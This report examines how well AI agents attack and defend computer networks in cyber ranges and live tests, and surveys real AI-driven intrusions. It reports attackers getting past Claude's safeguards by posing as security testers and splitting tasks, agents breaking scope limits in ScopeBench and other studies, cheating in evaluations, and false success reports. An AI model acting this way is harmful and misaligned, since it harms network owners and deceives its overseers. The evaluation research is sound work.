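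CSET warns that stronger attacker agents would be dangerous if someone leaked or stole them. It was unclear whether developers could build good defenders without them, so CSET recommends finding out which tasks require attacker agents and limiting both the agents' abilities and access to them.

### What ARENA measures

A defender can also fail against a familiar attack when its environment changes, just as learned attackers often fail on unfamiliar networks. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) warns of this problem, but most studies would not detect it. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, found that researchers usually test agents in the environment where they trained them.

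In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) propose a system that separates the attack, the environment, the information the defender receives, the defender and the rules it must follow. A researcher can keep the attack fixed, change the environment and see which part of the defence fails.

Their experiment used a simulated ransomware attack of five malicious events. They mixed these with three unrelated events and three harmless ones that looked suspicious, then recorded all 11 in three log formats. Two formats kept the facts about each event together but used different names for them. The third split some of the facts across separate rows, which the defender had to join.

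Two simple defenders that differed only in whether they could join the rows both detected all five malicious events in every format, and both raised false alarms about the three harmless lookalikes. But in the third format, the defender that could not join the rows identified the program or machine responsible for only three of the five events. A defender that blames the wrong program may leave the attacker's running. Counting only detections would have given the two defenders the same score.

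The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. It handled all five malicious events correctly in the first two formats but only one in the third. They did a single run to show that their system could evaluate such a model, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable the model is.

The main experiment shows that the measurement works, but not how common the problem is, because the two defenders were designed to differ in the ability the third format required. ARENA also keeps the attack the same, so a defender could pass by learning only that attack. A fuller test would change both the attacker and the environment, first separately and then together.

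### Have automated defenders reached real networks?

In about 2023, CSET found that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operational use, based on a review of published research and 23 interviews with experts. It counted only systems that devise and carry out their own response to an attack without direct human tasking, which excludes tools that just block known malware. CSET expected such systems to take years to reach operational use.

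Some defenders have since moved from simulators to trials on realistic equipment. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes a four-year research programme for the UK Ministry of Defence that was due to end in March 2025. One team installed a group of learned defenders on a stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system. Another put a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone system and reported successful integration in its first field trials. Some of the programme's tools were ready to support human defenders, but these trials do not show that an autonomous defender was protecting a system in operational use.

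Researchers have also become interested in language models. Dijk (2025) presents fully automated blue teams as a research direction, with Locked Shields as a case study. Barbieri and colleagues describe newer agents that investigate and contain attacks without human approval for each step, though they cite their own research software as the example.

The UK programme was also preparing to test defenders against less predictable opponents. BAE Systems was working with a US military research programme to test its agents against unfamiliar attackers and network layouts, and Accenture was due to run the programme's first exercise with a human red team.

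## How well do current agents perform in cyber ranges?

The best current agents can take over a small, well-secured company network in a cyber range without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published this result on 1 December 2026. Before April 2026, no model had completed even AISI's simulated attack on a weakly secured network. In both tests, nobody defended the network while the agent attacked it.

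### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier range and no route planted for the attacker to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The range took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

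The network has three separate parts, for corporate use, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that looks for attacks on individual machines. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agent started with a connection to the network but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrator control over the Windows machines in the research part, and it received no further guidance.

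| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long.

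AISI saw agents form hypotheses about the network's defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen agents work this way in its earlier ranges. The security firm Irregular found a similar improvement between models on tasks outside ranges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

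Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public versions might refuse the task. The range had no security team, human or automated, to respond to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it worked poorly with the range's virtual machines, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, so they could skip the machines on the network's outer edge. The result is therefore better evidence about attacking the inside of a hardened network than about breaking in from outside.

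Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to reassess their risks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's earlier results come mainly from a range called The Last Ones. It simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

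The conditions in this range favour the attacker. The agent begins with access to the network, and a planted chain of weaknesses leads to the goal. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alerts. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

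In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version from later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI notes that the same model can become noticeably more capable without a new public release. A developer's test of an early checkpoint may therefore be out of date by the time people use the model.

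The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the control system, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had the same problem. Those failures are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could attack industrial equipment.

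CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported with AISI that four publicly released models had completed The Last Ones by July, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder describes GPT-5.6 Sol and other models as nearly completing the range, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. This is good evidence that Zero Energy is much harder, despite the helpful conditions.

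AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in a summer evaluation acted against real people. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### How reliable is an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time?

Completing a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts leaves little room for error at each step. Suppose the steps are equally difficult and independent, and a single failure ends the attack. If the agent succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p³². A 60 percent completion rate therefore requires p = 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4 percent success at each step.

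An agent with a 30 percent chance of completing the whole attack has an average success rate of about 96.3 percent per step. Reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7 to 1.6 percent would double its chance of completing the attack, which is one reason results in ranges can improve suddenly.

The real steps are not equally difficult, however. An agent with a 96.3 percent chance at each step would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. Its three successful attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failed attempts averaged nearly 18 steps each, compared with about 12 if the chance were the same at every step. Probably the later steps were harder, or the agent ran out of tokens before it could finish them.

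Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, this gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or roughly 31 to 83 percent. The same formula gives these intervals for the other results:

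| Range | Model | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. If nine successes were divided at random between two sets of ten attempts, a gap of three or more would appear about 37 percent of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it really was better. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because it leaves out unfinished runs, some of which might have failed.

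The intervals are also valid only if every success was genuine. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator therefore has to check how an agent reached its goal as well as whether it did.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI has only a few ranges, so it measures progress over time with a larger set of short tasks. In each, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a probability of 80 percent and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed 80 percent of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

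AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year.

The faster estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, which used a different set of hacking tasks, found about five months.

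Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes would take about 23 months to reach 8 hours. But Mythos Preview appeared about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. The difference is partly because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at cyber tasks when it came out.

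These results also made the horizon very hard to measure. Evaluators estimate it by plotting a model's success rate against task length and finding where the curve drops to 80 percent. If the model succeeds at almost every task, the curve never drops that far. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell from its tasks whether Mythos Preview would start to fail at 20 hours or at 200.

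AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the models fail more often. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The published horizons of the best models therefore partly reflect the limit, and they have very wide margins of error.

### How the computing budget changes scores

An agent with more tokens can try more approaches, recover from more mistakes and spend longer reasoning. On one of AISI's six longest tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed with a limit of 2.5 million tokens but succeeded every time without it.

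In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect across several fields. In the cyber tests, they ran ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. Once a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier text with a summary.

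The researchers then checked whether performance was still rising at the limit. They compared the score y at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = (y(full) − y(half)) / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the number of percentage points a model would gain from ten times the budget if it kept improving at the same rate. For example, a model that solves 60 percent of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63 percent with 50 million has a g of 3 / 0.301, or about 10. The researchers treated a g below 1 as a sign that performance had nearly levelled off.

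All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached the token limit, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. The other two were Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, which seems to have lacked the necessary ability, and Mythos Preview, the newest, which had already completed most of the steps. An agent that fails at a fixed budget may therefore simply have run out of tokens.

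Newer models generally benefit more from a large token budget, so a small one can hide how much they have improved. In Zero Energy, an extreme case, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's 2.5 million limit for its short tasks. At the same price per token, even the $50 run would have used around 20 million. Under AISI's limit, the model would probably have failed every time and looked no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

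McFadyen and colleagues' cyber tests may have helped the models by showing whether they had completed the task, so a model that submitted a wrong answer had a signal to continue. An agent on a real network often has to determine this itself, and Peng and colleagues found that many agents report false successes.

### Open-weight models

Most attackers could afford the tokens these agents use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of using 100 million tokens on a range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable, and got less far through the range The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5.

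Developers cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies of it, and users can often remove its safeguards. AISI therefore tracks how long these models take to catch up with the best closed ones. It found that on short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched closed models released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

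Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, averaged 17 steps in the joint test with CAISI, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack only three months earlier, though it did so far more reliably. AISI had not yet published a Zero Energy result for an open-weight model when it announced the OpenAI results.

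### Ranges that resist

Some tests include more resistance than The Last Ones. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents had to get past defences on individual machines, and some did so by altering their attack code. But the agents left warning signs that a defender could have noticed, their results varied widely from run to run, and they struggled with long attacks after the first break-in. The test dates from June, and the Zero Energy results suggest that the best models have since become much better at long attacks. It is less clear whether they have also become better at avoiding detection, because Zero Energy had no defenders to respond to alerts.

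*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, recommends including active defenders in evaluations. It also reports that one model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against the same target. Evaluators therefore need to restore a range fully before each attempt, or a later agent may get credit for an earlier one's work.

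In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with endpoint detection, active monitoring and real-time incident response. The Zero Energy range has automated endpoint protection but no incident response. An attack that takes 15 hours would give a security team many chances to intervene, so adding a team could change the results considerably.

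## What does success in a range leave unproven about a real network?

A good result in a cyber range leaves two gaps. The *capability gap* is the difference between how well an agent performs in a range and how well it would perform on a real network, and better models can narrow it. Only better evidence can narrow the *assurance gap*, which is the difference between what people know about an agent's behaviour from tests and what they would need to know before releasing it, such as whether it would attack somebody else's machine.

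### From a simulator to an emulated network

Agents trained by reinforcement learning face a capability gap while still in the laboratory, when they move from a simulator to real software. Most work on automated defenders skips this step, according to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026).

A team at Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, built CyGIL to close this gap for attackers. Simulators often offer a single abstract "network discovery" action, whereas a real red team chooses among more than ten methods that work under different conditions. The team therefore trained agents on an emulated network, where the agent chose actions and Caldera carried them out with real tools (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021, *CyGIL*). In the harder of two tests, the agent started with control of one of nine machines and had to reach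 the server that manages accounts for the whole network. Training was slow because each attempt took about 20 to 30 minutes.

*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that automatically generates a simulator from records of attacks on an emulated network. The program counts how often each action led to each result. If an action worked in 7 of 10 attempts from the same position, it works 70 percent of the time in the simulator. Training took 7 to 20 days on the emulated network and 6 to 26 minutes in the simulator.

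The simulator covers only what earlier agents tried, and ten days of random actions did not produce a usable simulator. The team therefore alternated between the emulated network and a simulator, spending 35.5 hours on the network, 29 minutes in a simulator, about an hour back on the network and 4 minutes in an improved simulator. The resulting agent followed the best attack path in all 50 test runs on the emulated network.

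Those tests used the network that had supplied the data. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) then altered the network in four ways: they changed the addresses, changed the machines' names and order of discovery, added and removed machines, and moved important machines to other parts of the network. The agent completed all ten runs on each version, but every weakness and connection the attack needed was still there.

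The agent also coped with the changes because it no longer chose its targets. It picked only a type of action, and Caldera sent that action from every machine the attacker controlled to every destination for which it could form a command. The researchers call this a "smashing" attack, which spreads as far as possible before someone stops it. They were still working on an agent that could select a single machine. Their result is good evidence that a trained agent can reach its goal on a modified network, but an operator outside a range would want to choose which machines to attack, and this method does not allow that.

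In *NASimEmu* (2023), an agent trained in a simulator broke into firewalled parts of an emulated network with ten virtual hosts. When an unreliable connection made an action fail, the agent repeated it because the failure had not changed its observations. This worked in the experiment, but repeating failed actions on a real network could lock users out of their accounts.

Agents can also struggle when moved between simulators. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained an agent that won 99.1 percent of attacks in one simulator but only 47.4 percent in a second, even after the researchers translated the observations and actions into a common form. In a third simulator, the agent won none of 20 attempts with translation alone, but won 20 when the researchers added a neural network that made the observations more alike. They left full tests on emulated networks for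 later, and expect problems there from exploits that do not match the installed software, late results and services that respond unpredictably.

### Authorised tests on live networks

Agents based on language models need no training in a simulator, so the question for them is whether their scores in ranges predict their performance on live networks. The main evidence comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to spend at least ten hours on the test.

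The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model gives tasks to other models, which can work in parallel, and a separate module checks findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how difficult the flaw was to detect and exploit. Anyone who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. For example, a critical flaw with a detection score of 4 and an exploitation score of 5 would earn 17 points (8 + 4 + 5) if exploited, but 11 (8 + 4 − 1) if only confirmed.

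| Participant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The scoring formula doesn't penalize false reports, which helped the agents because eight of the professionals submitted only valid findings. In one case, ARTEMIS falsely reported logging in with a default password after the website had sent it back to the login page.

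ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight professionals found a serious flaw through a web page for controlling a Windows machine remotely, but ARTEMIS missed it and reported minor problems with that page. However, both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that no professional broke into, because modern browsers refused to open its outdated web page and ARTEMIS did not need a browser.

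The study also suggests that laboratory scores are a poor guide to live performance. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 did about as well in ARTEMIS (48.6 percent solved) as in CyAgent (45.9 percent). On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored almost three times as much as CyAgent. Incalmo, which had succeeded on 37 of 40 emulated networks in its developers' tests, stalled during reconnaissance on the university network and found nothing. The comparison is inexact because Incalmo used a different model and had a different task in the earlier tests. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that current benchmarks give limited guidance about which agents will do best against real targets.

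The live test had its own artificial conditions. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and its models are now more than a year old. Newer agents can take over hardened ranges, so they would probably do better on the university network too.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later comparison in an isolated range. Forty people had eight hours to test identical copies of a network. Half could use Claude Code with an inexpensive DeepSeek model, and the researchers also ran that combination without a person.

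| Tester | Average score | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| People without a language model | 27 | 3 of 20 |
| People with a language model | 66 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone (one run) | 76 | No |

The agent made 22 valid findings but kept working on one application at the edge of the network. One of the successful testers left that application when progress stalled and directed the model to another, which led into the network. An agent can therefore score highly by finding many separate weaknesses without showing that it could combine them into a deep intrusion. This was a single run with one model, so it does not show that stronger agents would get stuck the same way.

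### Have real intrusions already closed the capability gap?

Attackers have already used AI agents to break into real organisations, so some people would say this debate is out of date. Lin and colleagues point out that leading models scored about 50 percent or less on several security benchmarks while attackers were already using AI successfully, so the benchmarks may have understated the danger. Agents tested in *AgentCyberRange* also found flaws that were not part of the benchmark, which suggests that they do more than solve prepared problems.

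Real intrusions show that agents can work outside ranges. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, because attackers can try many victims and their failures rarely become public. Suppose an agent can break into 2 percent of networks. If it tries 200, it has a 98 percent chance of getting into at least one, and outsiders may hear only about the successes. That success rate may be enough for a criminal, but it would not be for a security tester or military unit assigned a particular network.

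The capability gap has therefore closed for some targets, but no one knows how many. The assurance gap is separate, because a successful intrusion does not show whether the agent also damaged systems its operator wanted to leave alone. Criminals have little reason to publish that information.

### What a range leaves out

Most ranges have no real users who could be harmed. On the university network, Lin and colleagues had to consider that even a large scan could slow down services people depended on, and that some attacks could alter or delete data. In a range, the operators can restore everything, as CyGIL did after every attempt in 3 to 40 seconds. Unless the evaluator also measured damage, an agent that wrecked a database on the way to its goal could get the same score as a careful one.

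Ownership is also simpler in a range, where everything usually belongs to whoever runs the test. A real company may rent servers from a cloud provider and give suppliers access to its network. Lin and colleagues had to explicitly exclude outside vendors and cloud providers from their scope. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) warns that an agent can leave its scope just by following a web redirect or looking up a machine's name. Written limits can also be ambiguous. If the scope excludes a site called "staging", it may be unclear whether "internal-staging" is allowed, and the paper proposes asking a person in such cases.

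A real defender may also lie to the agent. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing some of a vulnerable website's responses before the agent saw them. The website stayed the same, and the agent could still discover the truth by other means. The researchers ran five models in 225 pairs of tests, with one test in each pair using honest responses and the other using deceptive ones. An agent passed only if it found the evidence and used it to support its report.

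| What the agent had to establish | How the response misled it | Passed with honest responses | Passed with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could read another user's shopping basket | The basket appeared to be its own | 45% | 40% |
| A login token contained sensitive data | The data was missing from one token | 84% | 59% |
| It could manipulate the database | Successful attacks looked like failures | 44% | 0% |

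In the database tests, deception led agents to take a median of 14 additional actions, but none recovered the proof. A test that rewarded persistence would not have revealed this failure. The deception mainly hid real weaknesses and was not designed to lure an agent into attacking an outsider, which would be a more serious problem on a live network.

### Do agents stay in scope?

Researchers can measure one part of the assurance gap by giving an agent explicit limits and counting how often it breaks them. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) built 30 web tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something forbidden. They ran eight models on each task with and without the restrictions. An agent that submitted the hidden flag in a restricted task must have broken the rules. Another language model checked the records of the remaining attempts for violations.

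The two methods found violations in 558 of 1,440 restricted attempts, or 39 percent. Only 227 of these were visible from the submitted flags. The second method overreported violations. An expert checked 50 of its reported violations and found that 36 were correct. The tasks also put agents under unusual pressure, because real assignments often have a permitted solution.

The models' capability and their compliance with limits varied separately. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81 percent of unrestricted tasks and stayed within its limits in 70 percent of restricted attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71 percent but stayed within its limits in only 34 percent. The most compliant model, at 87 percent, was also one of the two least capable, so its record may partly reflect an inability to reach forbidden systems.

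Yu and colleagues found the same problem in their range, where the agent working alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts. Of the 20 people working with a language model, 15 went out of scope, compared with 2 of the 20 working without one. In one case, the model proposed testing a forbidden network and the tester selected that option. The model treated this as permission and continued even after noting that the network was outside the original scope.

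Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope activity on the university network, where a researcher watched each agent and could stop it. This is encouraging, but ARTEMIS ran only twice. An agent that left its scope in three out of four runs would produce two clean runs about 6 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that an agent leaves its scope in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 clean runs in a row, under conditions similar to real use.

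### A perfect score and the wrong machine

Even thousands of clean runs might not be enough, as an invented case shows. A delivery company wants to know whether an agent can take over its billing server, which is called billing-01 and has the address 10.0.4.20. The company builds a copy of its network in a range, and the agent takes over the right server in all 1,000 attempts.

On the live network, the agent first gains control of an accountant's laptop. The laptop has a private connection to an outside payroll firm, whose network uses the same range of addresses. Such overlaps are common because any private network can use addresses that begin with 10. From the laptop, 10.0.4.20 leads to the payroll firm's server, which is also called billing-01 and runs the same software. The agent takes it over and reports success.

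The agent did what had worked in the range, where the address 10.0.4.20 identified only one machine. Its 1,000 successes there don't show whether it checks who owns a server or only checks the address. A technical filter might not help, because 10.0.4.20 is on the list of approved addresses.

A better range could be simple, but it would contain two such machines and count an attack on the wrong one as a failure. People and models can confuse even machines with different addresses. In the study by Yu and colleagues, one tester submitted a report that attributed stolen passwords to the wrong machine on the same network.

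### What would an operational user need?

Someone who uses an agent against an opponent can't ask the network's owner which machines matter or rely on the owner to repair damage, as a tester with the owner's consent can. Operational use therefore requires at least four things that a tester can often do without, and the tests described so far only partly measure them.

| Need | What the operator must know | What these tests measure |
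|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | Whether this is the intended machine, and who owns it | Whether agents obey stated limits |
| Predicting effects | What else will stop working, and whether it can be restored | Mostly successful attacks, not side effects |
| Secrecy | Whether the defender will notice | Alerts, in some ranges |
| Recall | Whether the operator can stop the attack and remove what it left behind | Not scored |

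ScopeBench comes closest to measuring target identification, but it covers only web applications and counts every violation equally, so reading one forbidden page and deleting a customer's records would each count as one failed attempt. To measure how well an agent predicts the effects of an attack, an evaluator could ask it to list them beforehand, then compare the list with what happened.

Some tests provide indirect evidence about stealth. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which added active defenders, agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 were less stealthy than their instructions required. The paper notes that this probably made the defenders look better than they were. It also means that an operator can't assume an agent will be stealthy just because it was instructed to be.

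Removing what an agent has left on a network is harder than switching the agent off. Lin and colleagues could end a test by stopping the agent's program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. These measures would prevent new commands but would not by themselves remove software or accounts that the agent had already placed on other machines. In CyGIL, the central agent controls several such programs across the network. The test environment removes them when it resets, but an operator cannot reset someone else's network.

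## Who uses, or plans to use, such agents in real operations?

Hackers have used AI agents to break into companies and government bodies since at least September 2025. Investigators suspect that several of these campaigns came from China, although the public evidence is often thin. The US Army has agents that search its own network for intruders, and it is now buying one meant mainly for attacks. It is unclear whether the Army has already used an agent against an opponent.

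### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

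The attackers had built a scaffold that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source penetration-testing software. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and scan results would not have contradicted the attackers' claim.

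People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, and the agent did nearly everything in between:

| Stage | What the agent did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and looked for weaknesses | Which organisations to target |
| Break-in | Wrote an exploit and checked that it would work | Whether to go ahead with it |
| Movement | Collected passwords and worked out where each was valid | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
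| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to copy out and keep |

Anthropic estimates that the agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which at times reached several per second, but doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage. Two examples in its report suggest that people did less than the remaining 10 to 20 percent. In one, the agent worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes; in the other, the agent worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. If people worked longer when the agent did, they contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the total working time.

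In those few minutes, people decided whether to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and what to take, so none of these figures measures how much control they had. The agent worked alone between approvals.

The attackers also had to check the agent's work because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

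Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other firms could use to look for the same group. Its report also does not include the evidence that a state sponsored the attackers. Security researchers outside the company criticised these omissions, and some doubted that Claude had been as autonomous as Anthropic described. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it may have missed work that people did with other tools. It also had something to gain from the story, since it argues in the report that defenders need Claude to counter such attacks.

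The claim about the agent's abilities is now more believable because newer models have taken over hardened ranges without human help. No later test provides evidence about who the attackers were, so the attribution still depends on Anthropic's word.

### Mexico and the Hong Kong servers

Later cases left more evidence. The security company Trend Micro reports that a hacker group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent supported the group from the first break-in to movement between machines, and in some cases the attackers stole the data they wanted. Trend Micro drew on leaked conversations and used technical indicators from another report to confirm that both described the same group, a cross-check that Anthropic's report did not allow.

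In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held attackers' logs, attack code and source code stolen from victims. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan, attacked companies in Taiwan and financial firms on several continents, and begun reconnaissance in the United States.

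These attackers used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to think through ways around defences, rework exploits and create fake login pages. The tools helped substantially, but a person could ask for each of these tasks separately. The case is therefore good evidence that spies use language models, but weaker evidence that they let agents run an intrusion.

### The attack on Taiwan

The strongest claim of autonomy concerns an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, disclosed the attack on 12 August without naming Taiwan. Taiwan's government confirmed the next day that it had been the target.

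Over four days, the attackers' system mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted about 2,500 personnel records, according to Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. The attackers also targeted the nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the justice ministry as another target.

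Dream's account is based on the attackers' own working files, which the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT describes as an archive of 1,395 files covering 12 waves of attacks. The system used agents labelled A to Q, with up to eight running at once. One agent checked whether another's findings were real, and a third looked for new techniques when an approach failed. These roles address the common tendency of language-model agents to report false successes and persist with plans that won't work.

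Dream and the Taiwanese government disagree about how independent the agents were. Dream describes a system that decided what to do next without human intervention. Taiwan's digital ministry called the attack a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agents ran each wave autonomously but people redirected them between waves.

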